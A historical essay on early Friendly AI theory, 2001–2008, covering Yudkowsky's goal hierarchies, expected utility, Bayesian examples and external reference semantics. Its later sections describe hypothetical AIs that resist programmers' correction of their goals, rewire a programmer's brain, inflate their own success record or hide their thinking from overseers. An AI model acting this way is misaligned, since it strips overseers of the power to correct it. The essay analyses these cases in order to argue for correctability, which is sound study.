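# From goal hierarchies to utility functions in early Friendly AI writing, 2001–2008

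## The people, the years and the basic terms

Friendly AI is the name used by the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, for an artificial intelligence that benefits humans and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the Institute's research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a near-book-length theory of how to build such a system. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed, and gave a safe AI a hierarchy of goals with a single goal, Friendliness, at the top. By 2008, Yudkowsky and several other writers were using the language of economics and decision theory to describe advanced AI as an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. Some contemporaries favored neither approach and thought an AI should learn its motives or hold many of them at once.

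### People and venues

Much of the argument took place on mailing lists and blogs. The oldest venue was the Extropians list, the email forum of the Extropy Institute, a group that favored using technology to extend human life and ability. Yudkowsky began writing about AI there as a teenager. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's profile *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He later started his own list, SL4, for people who already took smarter-than-human intelligence seriously. The initials stand for "shock level 4", the top of his scale of how startling a possible future is. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from July 2000, according to an update to Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999).

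Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who from 2005 directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was arguing with Yudkowsky about the goals of AI by early 1999. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, warmly endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and later disagreed with much of its approach. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", whatever those goals are. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 that machines should learn their motives from human happiness.

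Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a background in physics, joined the discussion later. He intended the arguments in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) to cover any sufficiently powerful AI, from neural networks to theorem provers. By then much of the discussion had moved to Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Yudkowsky posted there for more than two years, and in late 2008 he and Hanson debated at length how quickly an AI could improve itself.

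### Goals, probabilities and utilities

Writing to the Extropians in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a goal as a mental image of a state of the world. A mind has that goal if it makes decisions that it predicts will bring the world to match the image.

Some goals matter only because they lead to others. A doctor who wants a patient to recover may need a drug, and may need to call a pharmacy to get it. The patient's recovery is a supergoal, something she values for itself. Getting the drug and calling the pharmacy are subgoals, and she has no reason to do either if the patient recovers without them. Later writers call supergoals terminal values and subgoals instrumental values.

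In *Re: ethics is knowable*, Yudkowsky (2001) added the terms "child goal" and "parent goal" to prevent a common mistake. They describe a relation between two goals. The telephone call is a child of getting the drug, which is a child of the recovery. Showing that X is a child of Y does not show that anyone ought to do X, since Y may itself be only a subgoal, or worthless. He also noted that a mind could in principle do without subgoals and judge each decision directly by whether it leads to the supergoal in the long run. Subgoals are "way stations" that save computing power but make the mind more complicated.

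Few decisions have certain results, so a mind that plans needs probabilities. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change it when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E),

where P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis when the evidence is likelier under that hypothesis than it is overall.

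A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o).

An expected-utility maximizer takes the action for which this sum is largest. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), a co-written introduction to the field, gives an example. Someone with no money can choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an even chance of $3 million or nothing. The gamble is worth more on average ($1.5 million against $1 million), yet many people would take the certain million, because the first million would change their lives more than the next two. Suppose this person's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $3 million are 0, 1,000 and 1,500.

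| | Nothing | $1 million | $3 million | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the outcome | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 | |
| Probability if she takes the certain million | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Probability if she takes the gamble | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 750 |

She should take the certain million. The gamble would become the better choice only if her probability of winning rose above two thirds.

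Bayes' rule can bring that about. Suppose the gamble pays when a coin lands heads, and the coin comes from one of two bags. Coins from the first bag land heads nine times in ten, and coins from the second land heads one time in ten. She doesn't know which bag the coin came from, so she gives each a probability of 0.5, which makes her probability of heads 0.5, as in the table. Then she sees a trial toss land heads. Her probability that the coin came from the first bag becomes (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9, and her probability that the next toss lands heads becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This change in her beliefs raises the gamble's expected utility to 0.82 × 1,500 = 1,230, so she should now accept it, although her utilities are the same as before.

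The numbers 0, 1,000 and 1,500 may look arbitrary. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how such numbers can come from preferences alone. Their theorem concerns lotteries: a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. It applies to an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
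- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with the same third lottery does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another on this scale. Utility in this sense summarizes preferences and need not track happiness.

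### Yudkowsky's designs before 2001

The 2001 theory replaced an earlier one that Yudkowsky had defended for about four years and later disowned. The earlier theory concerned a seed AI, an AI that understands and rewrites its own design. It held that programmers should give this AI no goals of their own choosing and leave it to work out what was worth doing.

The idea goes back at least to December 1996, when Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics*, imagined a perfect reasoner that starts without assigning value to any goal, and asked whether it would ever arrive at a goal with positive value. He answered that it would arrive at one or more, including the goal of finding out what the ultimate goal is, because if anything is worth pursuing, learning what it is must be a step toward it. He called this an "Interim" goal because its justification still contains an "if", whereas the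 justification for a final goal would contain no hypotheticals.

By September 1998 the idea had become part of a design. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished document of about 210 kilobytes in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*. One section covered "Interim Goal Systems", and another explained why an AI should have no "Asimov Laws", the rules of conduct built into Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Bostrom doubted that an AI could reason its way to goals, and Yudkowsky (1999) gave him the derivation in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*.

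In expected-utility notation, let q be the AI's probability that some goal has nonzero value. If no goal has any value, every action is worth zero. If some goal does, an action a is worth some amount V(a). The expected value of a is then q·V(a) + (1 − q)·0, and the difference between two actions a and b is q·(V(a) − V(b)). As long as q is greater than zero, its size doesn't affect which action has the higher expected value, so an AI that is almost certain that nothing matters should choose exactly as it would if it knew that something did.

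The cancellation is valid, but it leaves V unspecified. Yudkowsky expected general knowledge to fill it in. A rule such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it" holds for any goal, including one the AI has not yet identified. Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) indicated that his standard version tied the unknown goal to the advantage of superintelligence over present intelligence, because a greater mind will be better able to pursue whatever turns out to matter. This is reasonable, but it gives the AI no basis for deciding whether the greater mind should spare anyone.

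A commenter under a much later forum post, *Real meaning of life has been found*, asked why a system with no goals would carry out the calculation, and why a system with some other goal would care about the answer. Yudkowsky's design starts without goals but already has the machinery to compare values and act on the larger one, which answers the first question. The second is harder, since an AI that already has a goal has no evident reason to replace it with whatever the calculation yields.

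Yudkowsky had two reasons for refusing to build a goal into an AI. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) held that questions of morality are questions of truth, so a superintelligence would discard an arbitrary goal as it would a false belief. He gave an 85 percent chance that, at least in AIs designed by humans, there is a point beyond which rational goals are certain to win. His other reason concerned engineering, and in *Comparative AI disasters* he illustrated it with two AIs that share an architecture. One, which he assigned to Bostrom, starts with the fixed goal of maximizing joy, and the other has an Interim Goal System. They make nearly the same choices until each redesigns its own goal system. The second AI can rebuild its goals because the reasons for them are spread throughout its knowledge. The first may mistake its unexplained goal for a programming error and drop it, after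 which nobody can predict what it will do. He granted that either AI, if competently designed, would have asked for advice before changing its goals.

These were his reasons for what he called the Prime Directive: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The writer Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. In *Re: AI Prime Directive*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that the rule might be unachievable and reworded it more bluntly, saying that programmers should check the AI's reasoning, make sure it knows that it is fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". When Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, insisted that an AI must have at least one primary goal, Yudkowsky replied in a second message of the same title (1998) that the programmer need not be the one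 to impose it.

Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that the ultimate good might mean breaking humanity down for spare atoms, and said he had no idea whether it would. If superintelligences still needed matter and did not consider humans valuable, he wrote, "we're dead". He also gave a "moderate probability" to the possibility that all goals have zero value, in which case the AI would stop. The design therefore assumed that whatever is truly worth doing should be done, even at humanity's expense.

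Objections on the list gradually weakened the position. Bostrom suggested giving the AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leaving it free to revise that value if it discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky said he could accept this as the outcome of a debate but would have preferred to shape the AI's knowledge so that it reached the desired goals by itself, which would again let the programmers' wishes influence its goals, though indirectly. A month later, Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, attacked the first step of the derivation, arguing that "some goals have value" and "no goals have value" do not exhaust the possibilities if a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that he had already separated Interim goals from objective morality. The AI needed to assume only that one option in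 any choice is the most correct, and Fabulich was welcome to add "to the AI" to that assumption. With that addition, however, the argument gives no reason to expect different AIs to converge on the same ultimate goal.

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had partly changed his position. He wrote in his message on goals to the Extropians that programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there turned out to be no "meaning of life" to discover. Bostrom had made a similar proposal a year and a half earlier. Yudkowsky also wrote in the message that he would have to drop his other work at some point and write something specifically about Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI* appeared nine months later.

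### Main texts, 2001–2008

- 2001: Hibbard, "Super-Intelligent Machines", an article; a book of the same title followed in 2002.
- June 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- 2002: Goertzel, "Thoughts on AI Morality".
- 2003: Bostrom, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence".
- May 2004: Yudkowsky, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition".
- 2004: Hibbard, "Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research".
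- 2007: Omohundro, "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence".
- 2008: Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives".
- 2008: Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter that had circulated in draft since 2006.
- Late 2008: the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias.

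## The goal hierarchy in "Creating Friendly AI" (2001)

The earlier designs left the AI to work out what was worth doing. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave the AI Friendliness as its only supergoal. The AI pursues every other goal, including its own improvement, because it predicts that doing so will lead to Friendliness. He described Friendliness only loosely. A Friendly AI does what people ask as long as that hurts nobody else, and it does not cause involuntary pain or death. Most of the theory concerns how the AI should derive all its other goals from this one.

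### How desirability flows

A thermostat that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74 steers a house toward 73 without any picture of a 73-degree house. A mind with goals does picture the outcome it wants, and it picks actions by their predicted results, so its actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. A mind that wants a wet sponge will put the sponge in water, but if it believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire.

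The AI ranks its options by desirability, a number that starts at the supergoal and passes backward from effects to causes. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has 8.94. The AI chooses A, and the difference, 14.81, is A's value as a goal. If an event E has an 83 percent chance of bringing A about, E becomes a child goal of A, with a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If one of A's consequences then becomes less valuable and the desirability of doing A drops from 23.75 to 19, A's value as a goal falls to 10.06 and E's desirability falls to 8.35, although nothing about E itself has changed.

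Desirability usually passes along a whole chain of causes, but not always. In the earlier example of the doctor, suppose that one of the pharmacies she could call has only expired stock. Calling it gets her the drug, and the drug normally leads to a recovery, but the expired drug never does, so the call should have no desirability. A system that copied value from each goal to the step before it would wrongly treat the call as desirable.

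Self-improvement gets its desirability through such a chain. The AI predicts that improving itself will produce a more capable future AI, which will do more good if it is Friendly. A change that would make the AI smarter but hostile has no net desirability, so Friendliness never has to overrule a desire for it. Yudkowsky therefore called Friendliness the source of the AI's other goals, and rejected the picture of an AI that has its own desires and a set of commands to restrain them.

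### Cleanly causal goal systems and cached subgoals

Yudkowsky calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if it can be described completely in terms of decisions, supergoals and beliefs. Subgoals are not listed separately because they are beliefs about which events lead to which. The subgoal of getting the drug is the belief that getting it will lead to the patient's recovery, and getting it is desirable to the degree that it leads to that recovery.

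He also described the system mathematically, in a general form that allows several supergoals. Let d_i be the desirability of supergoal i, and F_i(w) the degree to which a state of the world w fulfills it. The desirability of w, and then of an action a, is

D(w) = Σ d_i F_i(w)

D(a) = Σ P(w|a) D(w),

and the AI takes the action with the highest D(a), a sum of the same form as an expected utility. For a Friendly AI the first sum has only one term, since there is only one supergoal. The formula contains no subgoals, which a mind with enough computing power could do without.

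No real computer could work through every possible state of the world, so an AI needs shortcuts. Yudkowsky described subgoals as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals", where "cached" means stored for later use. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, searched enormous numbers of moves but still had to count pieces, which matter in chess only as a means to winning. Yudkowsky expected any working goal system to be much messier than the formula, but he wanted the AI to regard the formula as the ideal and its own goal system as an approximation.

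Stored results can go out of date. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53. After eight weeks he asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has formed the habit of starting with "six", tells him it is 6:13. An AI that regards such habits as errors will look for them and record why it adopted each shortcut, so that it can drop the shortcut when the reason no longer holds. It can also recheck the whole chain from an action to the supergoal before it does anything important. Because checking takes computing power, the AI should look further ahead before an action that could do great or irreversible harm, such as dropping a refrigerator from a third-story window, than before opening a bottle of Coke.

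Yudkowsky considered mistakes of this kind among the least frightening. He expected an AI to make a hundred innocent ones before one that harmed anybody, and to make fewer as it became more intelligent. He had no record of such systems to base this prediction on.

### The programmers' means and the AI's ends

Yudkowsky held that programmers never have a good reason to turn one of their own subgoals, which they want only as a means to something else, into a supergoal for the AI. For example, they might want a young AI to concentrate on improving itself before it helps the people nearby. If they made self-improvement a second supergoal with more weight than Friendliness, the AI would go on improving itself even where this did people no good. He told them to ask why they want the improvement. They want it because a more powerful Friendly AI could do more for humanity later, and they can give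 the AI this reason instead. Most of the desirability in its goal system then comes from future Friendliness, so it spends most of its effort on self-improvement. It still gives some attention to the people around it, and so learns from experience what Friendliness is.

An AI that is given a means as its supergoal, without the reason people want it, also lacks the limits that the reason would set. People want a city's traffic to flow so that they can get where they are going. An AI with smooth traffic as its supergoal might run over pedestrians to raise average speeds because it has never considered that running people over is bad, even if it isn't fanatical about traffic. The same omission explains Yudkowsky's more extreme case of an AI that uses up the solar system to solve a mathematics problem.

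Human evolution produced a version of the problem. In February 2002 a member of the Extropians list who wrote as Zero Powers pointed out that genes gave people a desire for sex as a means to having children, but people now pursue sex without having children. He asked why a superior AI would not bypass its supergoals in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had "instructed" people to do certain things without "telling us why". The case supports his rule, because what was a means for evolution became an end for humans. But it does not answer Zero Powers, who doubted that any supergoal would survive a great increase in intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that the distinction between supergoals and subgoals only clarified the question, and that the answer needed further machinery to let an AI regard its supergoals as mistaken.

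A young AI will often fail to see why a means is worth adopting. The programmers can then tell it that the means is worthwhile, and it treats their statement as evidence. Yudkowsky called this an affirmation and worked through the example "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI starts with 10 percent confidence that this is true, and has expectations about what the programmers will say if it is true and if it is false.

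| What the programmers say | Probability if curiosity leads to discoveries | Probability if it does not | AI's confidence afterward that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does | 90% | 0.01% | 99.90% |
| It does not | 1% | 80% | 0.14% |
| Nothing | 9% | 19.99% | 4.76% |

One sentence from the programmers raises the AI's confidence from 10 percent to 99.90 percent, mostly because the AI thinks there is only a 0.01 percent chance that they would say such a thing if it were false. If it expected them to make this mistake one time in ten, the same sentence would raise its confidence only to 50 percent.

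Programmers therefore have a practical reason to be honest. If a fifth of the statements they label 99 percent certain turn out false, the AI will learn to read "99 percent" as 80. Yudkowsky acknowledged a circularity in this, since the AI's estimate of the programmers' reliability depends partly on what they tell it. He answered that the AI can test what they say about themselves. He also granted that if the AI already had reason to think their statements worthless, perhaps no amount of reassurance would help.

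### The lightning example

Humans learn partly through pain when they fail and pleasure when they succeed. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with causal goals can get most of the same benefit from Bayes' rule, and he used a thunderstorm to illustrate this.

"Creating Friendly AI" gives the example of an AI that has a camera, a microphone and control of a monitor in a room with a window. It cannot recognize objects, and registers only the volume of sound and the brightness of red, green and blue light. Its goal is a loud noise, which has a desirability of 100. One night, after the programmers have gone home, it notices that flashes of a certain color come between 1 and 30 seconds before loud noises. Brighter flashes are followed sooner, and by louder noises. The AI also knows that changing the monitor's display changes the light in the room. It hypothesizes that flashes cause noise, and considers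 flashing the monitor.

It is 80 percent confident in this hypothesis. The alternative, which happens to be correct, is that some third thing causes both the flash and the noise. If the hypothesis is right, a flash from the monitor will bring a noise 95 percent of the time. There is also a 1 percent chance that real lightning will strike at the same moment, again with a 95 percent chance of a noise. Flashing the monitor costs 1. The two options are then worth

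flashing: 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75.19

not flashing: 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95.

Flashing is worth 74.24 more, so the AI flashes the monitor. The camera registers the light, but no noise follows.

What the AI should now believe can be worked out by dividing 100 possible worlds in proportion to its earlier beliefs. The hypothesis is right in 80 of them, and in 76 of those the flash brings a noise. In the other 20 the hypothesis is wrong and, ignoring coincidental lightning, there is silence. The AI has heard nothing, which rules out the 76. The hypothesis is right in only 4 of the remaining 24 worlds, so the AI's confidence in it falls to 4/24, or about 17 percent. Another flash is still worthwhile. A second silence lowers the AI's confidence to about 1 percent, and it stops.

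| | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Value of flashing over not flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flash | 80% | 74.24 |
| After one failure | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| After two failures | 0.99% | −0.07 |

Yudkowsky rounded the confidence to 17 percent and 1 percent, which gives 14.99 and −0.06 in the last column. With these numbers, the value of flashing at confidence p is 94.05p − 1, so flashing is worthwhile only when p is above about 1.06 percent. The AI only narrowly decides to give up. If the penalty for each flash were 0.9 instead of 1, it would try a third time.

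The AI values the noise at 100 throughout, and only its belief about how to get it has changed. It doesn't need to feel frustration to stop repeating the failed action. Yudkowsky called this "Bayesian reinforcement". A failure also makes the AI less confident in whatever broader theory led it to expect success, and more confident in any rival theory that predicted the failure.

Besides discouraging failed actions, pain signals damage and draws attention to it. Yudkowsky relied on deliberate reasoning to serve these functions in an AI. An AI that trips on a banana peel while crossing a room can decide to give more weight to the rules that had suggested watching the floor. If it breaks a toe, it can work out that walking on the fracture will make later rooms harder to cross, and arrange a repair.

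He also suspected, without proof, that an AI would make the same decision whether it considered only the next attempt or also later ones. This is true if the AI has a use for only one noise, but not if it has a use for more, because a success would then teach it how to make them. After two failures, a third flash has an expected loss of 0.07 and about a 0.94 percent chance of bringing a noise. That noise would confirm the hypothesis and make a later flash worth 93.05. Counting just one later flash adds 0.0094 × 93.05, or about 0.88, so the AI should try again. An AI that looks far enough ahead can reach this conclusion without any special liking for experiments.

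### Curiosity without a drive

Curiosity is a harder test, because exploration usually finds nothing and an AI that wanted it only for its results might soon give up. Yudkowsky's solution was to have the programmers truthfully tell the AI that curiosity is rarely useful but occasionally very valuable. Suppose the AI is 98 percent confident that exploring leads to a discovery once in a thousand tries. Its confidence is still 97 percent after 416 straight failures, and falls to 90 percent after 1,694 and 1 percent after 8,483. Two failures were enough in the lightning example because the AI had expected a flash to work almost every time. If discoveries are valuable enough, curiosity as a subgoal can therefore last as long as a human drive, and the AI can start exploring without expecting a particular discovery.

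People most often asked Yudkowsky whether a subgoal could replace the supergoal, for example if the AI found curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. He thought this made sense for humans but not for the AI, which chooses by predicted effects on Friendliness and has no separate measure of interest to weigh against them. Giving up Friendliness for curiosity would be like taking the bottom block out of a tower to use as the capstone. This answer is sound for a cleanly causal system, but it does not show that people trying to build one will succeed. He relied on the AI to recognize any departure from that design as a bug and correct it.

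A subtler objection is that whatever part of the AI records success will become its real goal, so it will push that record as high as possible and neglect the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI judges imagined futures by its current supergoals. If it imagines a later self that records endless success but helps nobody, it sees very little Friendliness in that future and avoids it.

### Injunctions

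Yudkowsky used the term "injunction" for a planning rule whose justification lies at least partly outside the case at hand, so that one may follow it even when it looks useless or harmful. For example, a careful traveler leaves for the airport 30 minutes early every time, even when she sees no reason to expect a delay. She wastes the half hour on most trips, but the rule is worth following over many trips because missing a flight is far worse than waiting for one, and she can't foresee everything that might delay her, such as twisting her ankle in the terminal. An injunction is still a subgoal, because its whole value comes from its expected results.

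Humans also use injunctions to resist temptation. A dieter who reasons that one cookie is only 50 calories will face the same choice a hundred times, and a firm rule protects her better than deciding each time with the cookie in front of her. Yudkowsky warned against carrying this over to AI, because an AI does not feel the temptation. Making a rule unconditional strengthens it in a human mind, but in an AI it only makes the rule less sensitive to circumstances.

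Yudkowsky included injunctions because an AI has limited computing power and, at first, limited knowledge. Some actions have consequences too numerous or complex to be worth working out each time. Others have consequences that a young AI could not predict or would not recognize as bad. If someone hits it, for instance, it might decide to hit back without knowing how people would react to a machine hitting a human. He wanted the AI to have a rule against attacking humans even when an attack looks like a good idea.

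An ethical injunction is stricter and allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break the rule by mistake than to break it correctly. Yudkowsky's example is a rule against hiding its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Let q be the probability that breaking the rule really is right, given that the AI thinks so. If G is the benefit of breaking it rightly and L the harm of breaking it wrongly, the AI should keep the rule whenever

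(1 − q) L > q G.

Suppose the AI is right one time in ten when it is convinced it has found an exception to a rule, and that wrongly breaking the rule does ten times as much harm as rightly breaking it does good. The expected loss from breaking the rule is then 90 times the expected gain. This calculation already includes the AI's conviction, so the conviction gives it no further reason to break the rule.

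This creates what Yudkowsky called a paradox. A sufficiently intelligent AI ought to see when the rule no longer applies, but a young AI that believes itself sufficiently intelligent has probably gone wrong. He thought it was probably safe to let the AI drop the rule once it was well beyond human intelligence. He argued that humans overrate themselves when a rule is inconvenient, but an AI would not. The AI would still have to decide whether its own judgment was good enough to drop the rule. He also acknowledged that an AI that had stopped being Friendly might ignore its injunctions, while one that was still Friendly might not need them. In his view, their main use was to let a Friendly AI and its programmers work together to guard against a later version going wrong.

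### Claimed advantages over human-like drives

People hit back by instinct. An AI with causal goals would do so only if it predicted that hitting back would serve its supergoal, and Yudkowsky expected that it usually would not. An instinct would be faster, but giving itself one would be a bad choice by the AI's present goals. Yudkowsky estimated the gain in speed at between 0.01 and 1 percent, and the instinct would make the AI hit back in some situations where those goals forbid it.

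"Creating Friendly AI" attributes the human instinct to the way brains work. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so people have little time for long chains of reasoning and need ready-made reactions. The AI described in the paper runs on 32 processors at two billion ticks a second and can retrace a familiar argument almost at once. The estimate depends on this hardware and on the AI having already worked out the argument.

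Yudkowsky similarly argued that selfishness is a product of evolution and that an AI would lack it unless someone added it. A Friendly AI would look after itself for the sake of the people it could help, much as a person looks after a useful computer. Some readers expected selfish AIs to outperform Friendly ones, as market economies outperform planned ones. He answered that Friendly AIs could trade and compete wherever this gave better results, and could also cooperate in ways that selfish agents cannot.

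He also compared his design with one in which desirability spreads by association. In the thunderstorm, an AI of this second type would become fond of flashes because they occur together with noise, and would go on happily flashing its monitor without caring that no noise came. Yudkowsky drew three general claims from such comparisons:

- A causal goal system produces many useful behaviors naturally that an associative one would need special effort to produce.
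- A cleanly Friendly system can implement any feature of an associative system equally well.
- It never needs significantly more computing power, and a well-designed one would never be more than 1 percent slower.

The thunderstorm example supports the first claim. The second is easier to defend than it looks, because the programmers can always affirm that a behavior eventually leads to Friendliness, even if they can't explain how. This works only while the AI believes them, and Yudkowsky says a mature AI will discard an affirmation that turns out to be false. The third is a prediction about how a kind of machine would perform, and he noted that nobody had yet built one.

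## Top-level goals the AI could treat as mistaken

A cleanly causal goal system corrects its subgoals as its beliefs improve, but it has nothing above the supergoal to correct it with. If the programmers describe Friendliness badly, the AI will pursue the bad description with growing skill. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could recover from this error and from errors in the design of its goal system and in its programmers' philosophy. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better theory called "Creating Friendlier AI", the AI should recognize it as better and rebuild itself accordingly.

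### Why a certain AI resists correction

Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. Its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to remove it. The AI predicts that its future self will fulfill all three goals if it blocks the change, but only G1 and G2 if it allows it. It blocks the change because it judges futures by its present supergoals, the same rule that kept it from inflating its own record of success.

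Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to "love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the simplest version, the programmer protests that he meant something else. The AI understands the protest, but none of its goals gives it a reason to act on it. It answers that revising its goals would make the copies less likely, and starts making them.

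Trying to fix this by adding a higher goal, such as making the programmer satisfied with the goal system, only moves the fixed goal up a level, and the programmers still get it wrong. In the next dialogue, an AI with this higher goal readily gives up the copies and offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. He objects that the things he is satisfied with are what matter, and that changing his standards defeats the purpose. The AI understands why he is dissatisfied, but replies that he will soon be satisfied with this too.

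### External reference semantics

Subgoals don't cause this trouble, because the AI drops a subgoal once it learns that the subgoal no longer leads to the supergoal. The AI can also see in advance that this is a good policy, because evidence against a subgoal is more likely to appear if the subgoal is useless. Yudkowsky proposed treating supergoals similarly. Under external reference semantics, the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and it treats what the programmers say as evidence about that thing.

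In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 90 percent confident that X is Friendly. It divides 100,000 possible worlds by whether X is Friendly and what the programmer says.

| What the programmer says | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | AI's confidence afterward that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| X is unFriendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
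| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

If the programmer calls X unFriendly, the AI raises its probability that X is unFriendly from 10 percent to 99.90 percent. Silence counts as slight approval, because the AI expects programmers to comment more often on bad things than on good ones.

The same numbers give the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. An AI that ignored them would pursue G3 in every world and be wrong in 10,000. An AI that dropped G3 whenever they called it unFriendly would be wrong in only 1,009. These are the 1,000 worlds where G3 is unFriendly but the programmers approve or say nothing, and the 9 where they condemn it by mistake. Although the AI is 90 percent sure of G3, it expects to do better by letting them correct it. This depends on its belief that the programmers know something about Friendliness, since it would gain nothing by listening if it thought they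 were as likely to condemn a good goal as a bad one.

Attaching probabilities to supergoals is not enough to produce this behavior. If certain keystrokes raise or lower a number that determines how strongly the AI pursues a goal, the number is only a weight. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," Yudkowsky wrote. Such an AI would probably treat the keystrokes as its real standard, and the system would fail as it did with the programmer's satisfaction.

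The AI also needs the right idea of what it is pursuing. Yudkowsky compared three possibilities:

- The AI pursues whatever content it has stored under the concept "Friendliness". It can deceive itself, because it can replace the content with something easier and count that as success.
- The AI pursues a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's choices. It won't substitute an easier goal, since that would not fit the description, but it resists the programmers' improvements for the same reason.
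- The AI pursues something outside itself that the description only approximates. Rewriting the description would not change the thing, just as editing one's idea of the sky would not change the sky's color. The AI therefore has no reason to deceive itself, and it accepts corrections as information.

An AI of the last kind has to allow for two uncertainties when it judges a plan. In Yudkowsky's example, a future has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being correct. He multiplied these to get an 81 percent chance that the future is Friendly. Strictly, 81 percent is a minimum, because the future might be Friendly even if the description is wrong.

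Doubt about the description usually affects all the AI's options equally and cancels out, but it matters when an action would stop the AI from learning more about Friendliness. Suppose Friendliness requires either X or Y and the AI doesn't know which. It has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly alone and a 90 percent chance if it asks the programmers. Asking is better whichever answer is right, so the AI can see the value of asking before it knows the answer. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction, so it doesn't need a separate goal of obeying or pleasing the programmers. Later writers expressed a similar idea as uncertainty over utility functions.

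### Shapers and anchors

External reference semantics does not explain how the programmers know what is Friendly, or what the AI should do when they aren't there to ask. Yudkowsky approached this with the example of a traffic-control AI. Its programmers have told it, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. A falling refrigerator then hits all the programmers before they can say anything about vehicle 4,145. The AI begins to form expectations about its own supergoal. Suppose it assigns a 10 percent probability to its goal staying the same over time, and a 10 percent probability that the programmers would have said 40. The probability that the vehicle should go at 40 is then 1 percent, and with no evidence against this, the AI will send the vehicle at that speed.

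To form good expectations about moral questions, the AI needs to understand why its programmers say what they say. Yudkowsky used the term "shaper" for anything that affects which supergoals a person accepts, or that affects another shaper. Shapers include explicit principles, such as moral equality, and habits of thought, such as expecting a reason for unequal treatment.

In one of his examples, someone proposes that requests from people whose last names begin with "p" should count half as much as anyone else's. Most listeners would reject this because they see no reason for it. The proposer then claims that these people give 90 percent of all mime performances and deserve what they get. She has accepted that her rule needs a reason, and the one she gives includes a factual claim that anyone can check.

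Suppose a programmer sincerely believed this claim about mimes and told the AI to discount their requests. The AI could trace his instruction to a shaper (the demand for a reason) and a false belief about mimes. It would keep the shaper, correct the belief and conclude that the requests should count equally. This works less well if he has his facts right and simply hates mimes. The AI must then judge one shaper by other shapers, and Yudkowsky relied on people to justify themselves by principles that others share.

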